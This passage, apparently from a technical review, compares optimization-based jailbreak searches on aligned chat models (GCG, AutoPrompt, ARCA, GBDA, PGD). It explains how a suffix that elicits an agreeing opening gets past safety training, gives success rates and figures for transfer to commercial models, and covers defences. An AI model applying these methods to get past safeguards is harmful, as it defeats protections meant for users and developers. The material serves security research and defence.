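The fixed markers can even help an attack, by carrying the influence of the optimized tokens to the reply. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, took 1,000 successful GCG attacks, mainly on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and blocked the flow of information from the optimized tokens to the markers just before the reply. Nearly all the attacks then failed. When they copied the internal signals at the markers from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Distance made the problem harder for ARCA, at least on LLaMA, but a token search can still succeed against a chat model.

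### An objective that asked for unlikely words

The searches in the June 2023 evaluation had to make the model begin its reply with one particular toxic text. Carlini and colleagues chose a fixed target of a few tokens because it takes a single forward pass, whereas optimizing for toxicity in general would require generating a reply token by token and computing gradients through every step. They acknowledge that this choice may make the attack somewhat harder, since a model might more readily write a toxic word later in the reply than at the start.

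The difficulty may be greater than they suggest. Safety training makes such words less likely, especially as the first words of an answer to a harmless question. Some targets may also have been impossible to reach with any text, in which case a better search would not have helped. Jones and colleagues suspected this even for GPT-2, where GBDA found prompts for fewer than 1% of the three-token targets.

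Carlini and colleagues did not compare different objectives, so their experiment can't show how much this one contributed. The drop from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna is consistent with the explanation, but also with Vicuna really being more robust. The known-solution tests do show that ARCA often fails on an unlikely target even when the target is reachable and the model has no safety training.

### Estimates and relaxations

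ARCA's exact testing can't help if misleading first-order estimates keep every good token off the shortlist. This probably contributed to ARCA's failures, but Carlini and colleagues did not record how accurate its rankings were.

GCG uses the same kind of gradient estimate, and Li and colleagues later measured its accuracy. Among the shortlisted tokens, the agreement between the predicted and true rankings was only 0.044, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Adding a penalty for tokens with distant embeddings raised it to 0.285, which supports the idea that long jumps cause much of the error. The measurement covers only tokens the gradient had already shortlisted, so the gradient may still be useful for excluding the rest of the vocabulary.

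GCG succeeds despite inaccurate estimates, so they alone do not make a search fail, but they do increase the computation it needs. Li and colleagues cut the number of texts tested per request from about 256,000 to 32,000 by combining the distance penalty with a different way of sampling tokens from the shortlist and a change that stops the program from testing the same text twice.

GBDA has a different weakness, since a low loss on its mixtures of tokens doesn't guarantee that any real text works. This would explain why gradient descent rarely worked on text but worked every time on images, where the attacker can use the optimized values almost unchanged. This explanation is still an inference, because testing it would require comparing GBDA's loss on its final mixtures with its loss on the texts drawn from them, and the June 2023 paper reports neither. The explanation also can't apply to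 ARCA's failures, because ARCA evaluates real tokens at every step.

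## What greedy coordinate gradient changed

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, searches for a suffix, a block of tokens that follows a user's request and makes an aligned chat model carry it out. The request itself does not change. Zou and colleagues write that the parts of their method "have indeed existed in very similar forms in the literature", and credit the results to how they combined them. They changed the text that the search tries to make the model produce, how the search chooses a position to change, and how it trains one suffix on several requests and models.

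### Asking for agreement instead of an exact text

GCG's loss is the negative log-probability of a target string, as in earlier searches for a fixed output, but the target is new. In the June 2023 tests on Vicuna, ARCA and GBDA were used to make the model write a particular toxic text. GCG optimizes only for a reply that begins by agreeing to the request. For "Write a poem about rain", the target would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain", and the rest of the reply could be anything.

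Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not using a complete answer as the target. A request has many suitable answers, and the model may assign a higher probability to another answer than to the one the searcher picked. A complete answer also fits only one request, while they wanted a suffix that works on many. Longer targets are also less probable. If every token of a 300-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, while an opening of eight such tokens has a probability of 43%.

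Carlini and colleagues had already targeted only the first few tokens of a reply, because they found that a model that begins with harmful output continues with it without further control by the attacker. An agreeing phrase is probably an easier target than their toxic openings, because chat models often write such phrases in answer to harmless requests.

The agreeing phrase came from jailbreaks, prompts that people write by hand to get around a model's safety training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, describe one type, prefix injection, in which the prompt tells the model to start its reply with a harmless-looking phrase. They attribute its success to competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict ordinary text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. The model follows the instruction because it is harmless, and is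 then likely to continue with the answer because a refusal rarely comes after an enthusiastic "yes" in ordinary text.

As a check, Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeing phrase with "Hello!", and GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. So the wording of the opening matters, but the test does not show which part of the training causes this.

Zou and colleagues found that asking for such an opening in words worked only occasionally, and that slightly better safety training often stopped this from working. GCG instead searches for whatever tokens make the opening probable. Even so, part of one suffix it found read like an instruction to begin the reply with agreement.

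### Why the target repeats the request

The target repeats the user's request because the search could otherwise succeed by overriding that request. A shorter target would be easier to reach, and according to Zou and colleagues, the first target token alone was often enough in attacks that used images. With text, however, a suffix that tells the model to never mind and tell a joke instead also makes "Sure" a likely first word.

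Suppose the search compares two suffixes for the request about rain. The first makes the model tell a joke instead, while the second still lets it respond to the request.

| Part of the target | Probability with the diverting suffix | Probability with the other suffix |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure," | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "here is" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "a poem about rain" | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Loss on "Sure," alone | 0.11 | 0.69 |
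| Loss on the whole target | 4.93 | 1.02 |

A search that scored only the first part would keep the diverting suffix. With the whole target it keeps the other one.

Even the longer target is a proxy for the answer the attacker wants. The loss doesn't measure that answer, so the method depends on models rarely writing the entire opening and then refusing.

### Why the opening was enough

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered a better-supported explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

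Qi and colleagues first showed that such an opening can prevent most harmful answers even in a model with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had none, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore appear almost perfectly safe even if training teaches it little more than how to start a refusal.

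Qi and colleagues then compared the next-token probabilities of the aligned and base models along harmful answers. The two differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the aligned models had to continue the beginning of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as that beginning grew longer. This supports GCG's objective only indirectly, because the beginnings came from real harmful answers and gave the model more harmful material to continue than "Sure, here is" does.

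The training procedure could easily produce this weakness. People who write example answers don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In RLHF, the model is trained on ratings of its own replies, and once its replies to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, almost none of them show a recovery from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which made models more robust to several attacks, including optimized suffixes.

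Developers of defences have since built on the same explanation. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes GCG as an attack on the first few tokens and lists defences that protect them, including SafeDecoding, which guards the first two tokens of a reply, and MOGU, which guards the first five. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still called the safety training of current models shallow, citing Qi and colleagues rather than measuring it again. Its own model writes an assessment of the conversation and gives a decision before it answers. Safety training then changes the probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, so the effect is no longer concentrated in the first few tokens.

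### Comparing swaps at every position

GCG approximates the exhaustive greedy search, which Zou and colleagues found usually performs well but is impractical in most settings. It repeats four steps:

1. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position of the suffix. The program uses it to make a separate shortlist of the k best tokens for each position.
2. It draws B swaps at random. For each one, it picks a position, then a token from that position's shortlist.
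3. It runs the model on all B changed texts and computes their true losses.
4. It keeps the text with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are 640,000 possible single-token swaps at each step. The program uses the gradient to shortlist 256 tokens for each position, which reduces the possible swaps to 5,120. It then tests 512 random draws from these, or about a tenth.

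Greedy coordinate gradient draws uniformly from each shortlist, so the token with the best estimate is as likely to be drawn as the one ranked 256th. As with AutoPrompt, errors in the estimates matter only if they keep good tokens off the shortlists.

Unlike GCG, AutoPrompt chooses one position before it makes a shortlist, then tests tokens only there. Zou and colleagues call this difference a "seemingly minor change" but found that it had a surprisingly large effect with the same number of forward passes per step.

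To see what the change does, suppose that only one of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps would lower the loss. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, it picks the right one in 5% of steps, and then finds the useful token by testing the whole shortlist. In the other 95% it has no chance. GCG never tests a whole shortlist, but each of its 512 draws can hit the useful swap, wherever it is. The chance that at least one does is

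$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5120}\right)^{512} \approx 9.5\%$$

GCG is therefore almost twice as likely to find the swap in a given step, but only because it tests more distinct swaps. A single position has only 256 shortlisted tokens, so AutoPrompt can't use 512 trials without repeating some. With 256 draws, GCG's chance would be 4.9%, no better than AutoPrompt's. If AutoPrompt went through the positions in order, it would need 10.5 steps on average to find the swap, about the same as GCG with 512 draws.

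### Choosing the best position

The more important gain appears when many swaps would help, but by different amounts. Suppose the best swap lowers the loss by 0.05 at the first position, 0.10 at the second, and so on up to 1.00 at the twentieth. Suppose also that ten tokens in each position's shortlist give that reduction and the rest don't help. The table gives the average reduction from one step.

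| Search | Swaps tested | Average reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| One random position, whole shortlist | 256 | 0.525 |
| All positions, random draws | 256 | 0.92 |
| All positions, random draws | 512 | 0.97 |

AutoPrompt finds the best token for the position it is searching, but that position is usually not one where a swap helps most. GCG's candidates nearly always include a good token at one of the best positions, and GCG selects that swap by comparing the candidates' true losses. GCG keeps this advantage when both methods test the same number of swaps.

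Greedy coordinate gradient's advantage over AutoPrompt depends on each position having several good tokens. If each shortlist had only one, 512 random draws would lower the loss by 0.59 on average, hardly more than AutoPrompt's 0.525, because they would miss most of the good swaps.

Choosing the position in advance also wastes steps when that position already holds a good token. Suppose a text in the four-token example has two positions, and its total score is the sum of their scores. The first position holds c, the best token, and the second holds a. Any swap at the first position lowers the total by at least 0.25. A search that compares both positions finds the swap from a to c at the second, which raises the total by 1. Choosing the position in advance will waste more steps as the search progresses and more positions hold good tokens.

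In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared swaps across the whole text using estimates of their effect on the loss. Shin and colleagues computed the true loss for candidate swaps, but at only one position per step. GCG combines the two approaches by considering swaps across the whole prompt and using only the true loss to compare positions. Zou and colleagues suggest that a version of ARCA that compared all positions might improve on GCG, but they kept the simpler method.

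The published GCG algorithm makes the best of the 512 swaps it draws, even if that swap raises the loss. This can move the search away from a text that no single swap improves, but it can also undo progress. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes a version that accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss.

That paper also uses the search for the opposite purpose. The search adds tokens to a model's safety instructions, and the loss depends on how the model's internal signals differ between harmful and harmless requests. Its four steps are nearly the same as GCG's, so the search does not depend on the agreeing-reply objective.

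### One suffix for many requests and models

To find a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues trained it on 25 at once. Each request has its own target, which repeats that request. The program adds up the losses:

$$\min_{p} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m_c} \mathcal{L}_j\big(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p\big)$$

Here p is the suffix, x⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th request, 𝓛ⱼ is the loss on that request's target, and m_c is the number of requests currently in use. The program shortlists swaps using the sum of the gradients, then picks the swap with the lowest summed loss.

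Wallace and colleagues had done much the same in 2019. They averaged the loss over a batch of inputs, which is equivalent to summing it when choosing the best swap. But they used whole batches from the start, while GCG begins with one request and adds the next once the suffix succeeds on every request in use. Zou and colleagues found this gave better results than starting with all the requests. They don't explain why, but a suffix that already works on a few requests is probably a better starting point for the next one than a suffix that works on none.

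Starting with fewer requests also takes less compute. Each of the 512 swaps needs a forward pass for every request in use, so a step takes 512 passes with one request and 12,800 with 25. But if the suffix keeps failing on one request, no later requests enter the search.

Another difference from 2019 is that GCG limits the length of each request's gradient to 1 before adding the gradients up. Otherwise one request could determine the shortlists. If two gradients point in opposite directions and have lengths 10 and 1, their sum points in the direction of the longer one. With the limit, they cancel out, and the other requests determine the shortlists. The exact test doesn't limit the losses, so a request with a very high loss can still have a large influence there.

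The same sum can include losses from several models. Wallace and colleagues had averaged gradients over two models in their inference and reading-comprehension attacks. Their inference models both used GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, so the program could average the embedding gradients. Zou and colleagues combined the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, whose embedding gradients can't be averaged because they differ in length. GCG's gradient is with respect to the one-hot vectors and has one entry per token in the vocabulary. If two models share a tokenizer, their entries correspond to the same tokens, so the program can add the gradients.

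For one suffix, Zou and colleagues also included two sizes of Guanaco, another chat model based on LLaMA. They wanted suffixes that also work on models whose weights are not public. A lower loss on the training models did not always make a suffix work better on other models. In the run with four models, success on other models rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss kept declining slowly. The suffix had probably started to fit peculiarities of the four models.

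### The methods side by side

Zou and colleagues ask why nobody had built such an attack before, since its components already existed. They suspect that researchers were still thinking in terms of text classifiers, where an attack must not change the correct label. Attacks on aligned chat models do not have this restriction, because no added text should make a harmful response acceptable, so the search can use any tokens.

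The table compares the methods by the choices that distinguish them.

| Method | Loss or objective | How it proposes tokens | Exact testing | Choice of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Raise the loss on the correct label | Gradient ranks all swaps | None when choosing swaps | Compares all positions by estimate |
| Universal triggers | Loss for the wanted output, averaged over inputs | Gradient shortlist at each position | Whole shortlist, combined with each trigger in the beam | Left to right |
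| AutoPrompt | Raise the probability of the correct answer over a batch | Gradient shortlist at one position | Whole shortlist, on a second batch | Fixed before the shortlist |
| GBDA | Margin by which a wrong label leads, with penalties for unnatural text and changed meaning | Gradient descent on token probabilities | Texts sampled at the end | Adjusts all positions at once |
| PEZ | Depends on the task, such as similarity between prompt and picture | Gradient descent on a soft prompt, then the nearest tokens | None between alternative swaps | Adjusts all positions at once |
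| ARCA | Score for the behavior plus log-probability of the output | Gradients averaged over random tokens, plus exact probabilities for output tokens | Whole shortlist | Each in turn, prompt first and then output |
| GCG | Negative log-probability of an agreeing opening, summed over requests and models | Gradient shortlist at each position | Random sample from all shortlists | Compares sampled swaps at all positions by true loss |

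## How much of the gain came from the search

GCG combines a new target with a new way of choosing token swaps, and either change could explain why it worked on chat models after ARCA and GBDA had mostly failed. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA using the same targets for all four, so differences in the results come from the searches.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" introduced AdvBench and used it for the comparison. The benchmark has 500 harmful strings, which are 3 to 44 tokens long (16 on average), and 500 harmful requests. An attack on a string succeeds if the model writes it exactly, and an attack on a request succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry it out. The comparison used the first 100 strings and the first 100 requests. The optimized tokens made up the whole user message for strings and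 were added after the request for requests.

Each method optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps. AutoPrompt used GCG's settings, shortlisting 256 tokens per position and testing 512 candidates per step. PEZ and GBDA ran from 16 random starts at once and kept the best result.

| Model and method | Exact strings | Loss on strings | Requests, one suffix each | One suffix for 25 requests | Same suffix, 100 new requests |
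|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57% | 0.3 | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3% | 0.9 | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PEZ | 0% | 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GBDA | 0% | 5.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

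AutoPrompt, whose search method dates from 2020, did almost as well as GCG on requests to Vicuna when its target was an opening that agreed to the request. In June, a month earlier, ARCA had succeeded only 8% of the time on an aligned version of the same model. The target was not the only difference, since ARCA started from harmless conversations and searched for a particular toxic text. Still, such a large rise with an old search method suggests that the target explains much of the improvement on Vicuna.

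However, PEZ and GBDA used the same target and succeeded on at most 11% of the requests, so the target alone was not enough for every search method.

### Where the search made a difference

GCG's search had its clearest advantage when the model had to output an exact string. The losses in the table are probably averages per target token. If so, AutoPrompt's loss of 0.5 on Vicuna corresponds to a typical token probability of 61%, and GCG's loss of 0.1 to one of 90%. For a string of 16 tokens, the probability of the whole string is then about 1 in 3,000 with AutoPrompt and 1 in 5 with GCG. A moderate difference in loss has a large effect on success here because a single wrong token fails the attempt. By contrast, a reply to a request can deviate from the target opening and still carry out the request.

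The search also mattered on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the evidence there is weaker. With a separate suffix for each request, GCG led by 56% to 45%, a gap that could be due to chance with only 100 requests. With one suffix for many requests, the gap on new requests was 49 percentage points, but this compares a single suffix from each search, so another run of either might change it.

GCG's shared suffix also had a higher success rate on Llama-2 than its separate suffixes, at 88% compared with 56%. The search for a shared suffix uses more computation because it tests each swap on up to 25 requests. The extra computation can't fully explain the gain, since AutoPrompt had the same extra computation and its success rate fell from 45% with separate suffixes to 36% with a shared one.

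### What the comparison leaves open

Zou and colleagues did not test Wallace and colleagues' trigger search or ARCA, even though ARCA's failure on Vicuna was part of the reason to look for a better attack. Their results therefore can't show how either method would have done with the start of an agreeing reply as the target.

The settings may also have put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. Its shortlist was too short to supply 512 different candidates, so at least half of its 512 tests were repeats. A longer shortlist would have let it test a different candidate each time.

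No experiment combines both kinds of target with both searches on the same task. The closest comparison is between the two parts of AdvBench. On Vicuna, moving from exact strings to requests raised AutoPrompt's success rate from 25% to 95% and GCG's from 88% to 99%. On Llama-2, AutoPrompt's rate rose from 3% to 45%, while GCG's hardly changed. The easier target seems to have made up for much of AutoPrompt's weaker search, but the two parts also differ in what the user message contains and what counts as success. A clean test would run both searches on the same requests, with either a complete answer or an agreeing opening as the target, and judge all replies the same way.

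Tests on commercial models partly show what the agreeing opening achieves without any search. Zou and colleagues tested five models on 388 requests, sent alone, with an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's", or with suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna and Guanaco.

| Model | Request alone | Opening requested in words | One GCG suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
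| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Asking the models in plain words to begin with the opening achieved little, so the attack needed optimized tokens on these models. In the last column, the attacker had several attempts per request, and for PaLM-2 an attempt counted as a success if any of eight replies complied. The test didn't include any older search method, so AutoPrompt's suffixes might have transferred just as well.

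### How to count a success

Matching a reply against an exact string is easy, but Zou and colleagues note that deciding whether a reply carries out a request may require human judgment. AdvBench's automatic rule counts a reply as a success if it contains no typical refusal phrases.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, tested this rule and found that it agreed with human labels only 69.9% of the time, compared with 93.2% for a classifier they had trained for the purpose. They also gave it three kinds of unusual reply:

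- It counted 71.8% of random harmless paragraphs as successes.
- It counted 64.8% of harmful replies to a different request as successes.
- It missed 54.8% of the replies in which a model first refused and then complied anyway.

The rule can therefore both overcount and undercount successes. Overcounting is the greater danger for token searches, because a string of gibberish can confuse a model into writing something irrelevant that contains no refusal. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the number of tokens generated in each reply could change measured success rates by up to 30%, and earlier papers had used different lengths.

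Errors like these could have hidden a difference between AutoPrompt and GCG on Vicuna, where both scored close to 100%, but they can't explain GCG's lead on exact strings.

### The older methods under one judge

Mazeika and colleagues then ran GCG, AutoPrompt, PEZ, GBDA and universal triggers again, using their classifier to judge replies of up to 512 tokens. They adapted the older methods to chat models the same way Zou and colleagues had. They left out ARCA because its released code did not work well for targets longer than a few tokens.

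The table shows success rates on 200 self-contained requests. The last column gives the rate for the same requests without any added tokens, and the last row averages 19 open-weight models.

| Model | GCG | AutoPrompt | Universal triggers | GBDA | PEZ | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 90.0% | 75.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% | 18.2% | 21.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 87.0% | 47.0% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
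| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.5% | 17.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 36.0% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of 19 models | 69.1% | 54.9% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 32.2% | 29.6% |

AutoPrompt raised the average success rate about 25 percentage points above that of the plain requests, and GCG raised it about 40. AutoPrompt's 2020 search therefore achieved nearly two thirds of GCG's improvement when used with the new target. GCG's advantage was again larger on Llama-2, where it succeeded about twice as often as AutoPrompt at every model size.

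On Vicuna-7B, the gap between them was 14.5 percentage points, against 4 in the 2023 comparison. The stricter judge may be one reason for the difference, but the requests also differed, and this was a later version of Vicuna, built on Llama 2. So the near-tie of 2023 may not hold for Vicuna in general.

Plain requests would have succeeded almost as often as PEZ and GBDA, so most of those methods' successes needed no attack. On both versions of Vicuna, their tokens slightly lowered the success rate. Universal triggers did no better there, but they reached 66.0% on another chat model, Baichuan 2 13B, which complied with only 12.5% of the plain requests. Mazeika and colleagues say their version of the trigger search updated each token once, whereas Wallace and colleagues repeated the updates until the trigger stopped improving. The low average for universal triggers may therefore understate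 what the original method can do.

The benchmark also includes a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. During training, they kept updating a pool of GCG suffixes, lowered the probability of the agreeing opening after each one and raised the probability of a refusal. Against this model, neither GCG nor any older token search succeeded on more than 0.1% of the self-contained requests. But TAP, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language, still succeeded 76.5% of the time. GCG and the older token searches evidently depended on the same weakness, though the experiment does not separate the effects of their shared target and their unnatural text.

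### Equal computation on random strings

*Claudini* (2026) compares the searches without using harmful requests. Each search chooses 15 tokens to make a model write a target of 10 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Safety training doesn't specifically discourage the model from writing such a target, and the target has no meaning that could help the search.

The paper tests 33 methods and gives each the same amount of computation, enough for roughly 300,000 forward passes on a model with 7 billion parameters. Backward passes also count toward this limit, so methods that compute many gradients take fewer steps. The table gives the average loss per target token, where lower is better.

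| Search | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.15 | 3.55 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 7.62 | 4.43 |
| ARCA | 9.51 | 8.72 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 12.26 | 7.11 |
| Universal triggers | 8.12 | 7.29 | 8.99 | 4.73 | 12.01 | 8.23 |
| AutoPrompt | 7.55 | 6.66 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 11.67 | 9.24 |

GBDA and PEZ did worse still, with average losses of about 11. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4. GCG's search is therefore clearly better than the older ones when neither the target nor the amount of computation gives it an advantage.

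However, GCG rarely comes close to producing these strings. Its average loss on them is 4.43, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1%. GCG did much better on the strings in AdvBench, which are ordinary language.

ARCA beat GCG on both Gemma models, although its results varied widely across targets. In the earlier comparison by Jones and colleagues, ARCA beat AutoPrompt but used more computation per swap. With equal computation, as in the table, ARCA still beats AutoPrompt on the two Gemma models but loses to it on the other three. Averaging gradients over random tokens, as ARCA does, may be worth the extra computation only on some models.

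ARCA also beat GCG's published code in the 2023 competition that Maloyan and colleagues describe, scoring 0.358 against 0.068. Universal triggers scored 0.03, and the winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987. The organizers had planted the target strings in the model during training. One team found that a search went much faster when it started from an input that had already worked for another planted string, a shortcut that may not exist in ordinary models. Simple evolutionary searches, which change texts at random and keep the best ones, also did well without using gradients.

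Rankings evidently depend on settings and implementation as well as the basic method. In *Claudini*, automatically tuning GCG's settings lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. The table with these results includes no search method from before July 2023, so it doesn't show how much tuning would have helped the older ones.

### A stronger search that was still costly

GCG got better results, but it was still a slow and limited optimizer. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that one attack on two models took 513,000 model evaluations, 100,000 to a million times as many as an attack on an image classifier.

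Jain and colleagues also tried to make GCG find text that both works and reads naturally, which had been a goal of GBDA and FluentPrompt. GCG's usual suffixes are so unnatural that a filter based on perplexity caught at least 99% of them on all five models tested. Jain and colleagues added a penalty for high perplexity to the loss, but the search could not achieve both goals. At the largest penalty where the attack still had any effect, only 20% of the suffixes passed a filter that checks the text in windows of ten tokens.

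This kind of filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary user prompts, so it would be hard to use alone. The experiment fits the results on random strings. GCG does well when many different texts would work, and much less well when an extra condition rules most of them out.

### Relaxation did better in a different form

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) showed that GBDA's low scores came in large part from its particular form of relaxation. The low scores of GBDA and PEZ therefore do not show that gradient descent on continuous weights cannot work against chat models.

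PGD also runs the model on weighted averages of token embeddings. GBDA's softmax never makes a weight exactly zero. PGD changes the weights directly, then replaces them with the nearest set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If a gradient step produces weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.1 for three tokens, PGD changes them to 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which removes the third token. A softmax of the same three numbers would give 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19. In one example, PGD reduced about 65,000 possible tokens to an average of about ten per position.

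A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weights can be spread, as measured by

$$1 - \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j^2$$

where πⱼ is the weight of token j. This value is 0 for a one-hot vector. For the misleading mixture of tokens a and d in the four-token example, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, it is 0.44. Lowering the limit during the search pushes each position towards a single token.

PGD also tests real text after every gradient step. It takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the result and keeps the best text so far. GBDA tests real texts only at the end.

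With 60 seconds of computing time per request on Vicuna-7B, PGD succeeded 87% of the time, GCG 83% and GBDA 40%. Geisler and colleagues tuned PGD's settings on the same model and half of the same 100 requests, and they ran 25 PGD searches in parallel, both of which favour PGD in a timed comparison. They also judged success by checking for refusal phrases, which tends to overcount successes.

GBDA's 40% is also much higher than the 4% in the 2023 comparison. Geisler and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings for GBDA, so the 2023 figure may partly reflect poor settings, although the different ways of judging replies could also matter. When Geisler and colleagues removed the second projection and an option to vary the length of the suffix, PGD's loss rose only from 0.078 to 0.092. They therefore attribute most of PGD's advantage over GBDA to the way it represents the weights.

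Geisler and colleagues did not test Llama-2, the model on which the 2023 searches had differed most. *Claudini* compared PGD with GCG on random strings, without a tuning advantage for PGD. PGD had a lower loss than GCG on Llama-2 (3.54 compared with 4.15) and almost the same average loss over all five models (4.44 compared with 4.43).

Work on relaxation has continued since. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) multiplies each weight by a positive factor at every update, so no weight can become negative. In *Claudini*, an AI agent wrote and tested new search programs by combining published ones. Its best programs for random strings built on ADC, a 2024 relaxation that starts with many tokens per position and gradually narrows them down. They reached an average loss of 1.85, compared with 3.23 for the best published method, but on Llama-2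 they did no better than GCG.

The idea behind PEZ, running the model on real tokens while adjusting continuous values, has fared worse. When the agent added a similar step to ADC, the loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 11.9, while other ADC variants reached losses below 1. The agent tried this only once and did not tune the settings, so the result is weak evidence of what a careful version could achieve.

### Searching without a gradient

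The 2023 comparison could not show whether gradients are necessary, because every method in it uses them. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used random search instead. Their program makes random changes to the suffix and keeps those that make a chosen token, such as "Sure", more likely at the start of the reply. This requires the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

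Andriushchenko and colleagues combined the suffix with a prompt template. They first wrote the template by hand, sometimes adapting it to a particular model, and then used random search to improve on it. They report that even the latest aligned models of early 2024 were not robust to such attacks.

The hand-written template probably accounted for much of the gain. *Claudini* tests the same random search without the template or the starting suffixes prepared for particular models. Its average loss on random strings was 12.33, higher than that of any search from before July 2023. *Claudini* cautions that a poor result in this test doesn't make a method weak, because some methods rely on features that only help with harmful requests. Still, the result suggests that the gradient is useful when the search starts without such help, and less important when a person has already written a prompt that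 nearly works.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Anthropic's Claude models, which did not provide token probabilities, using either prompts transferred from another model or prefilling. They report a 100% success rate on all the Claude models of the time. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Some commercial services allowed this. Where prefilling worked, the attack needed no search because the attacker could write the agreeing opening directly.
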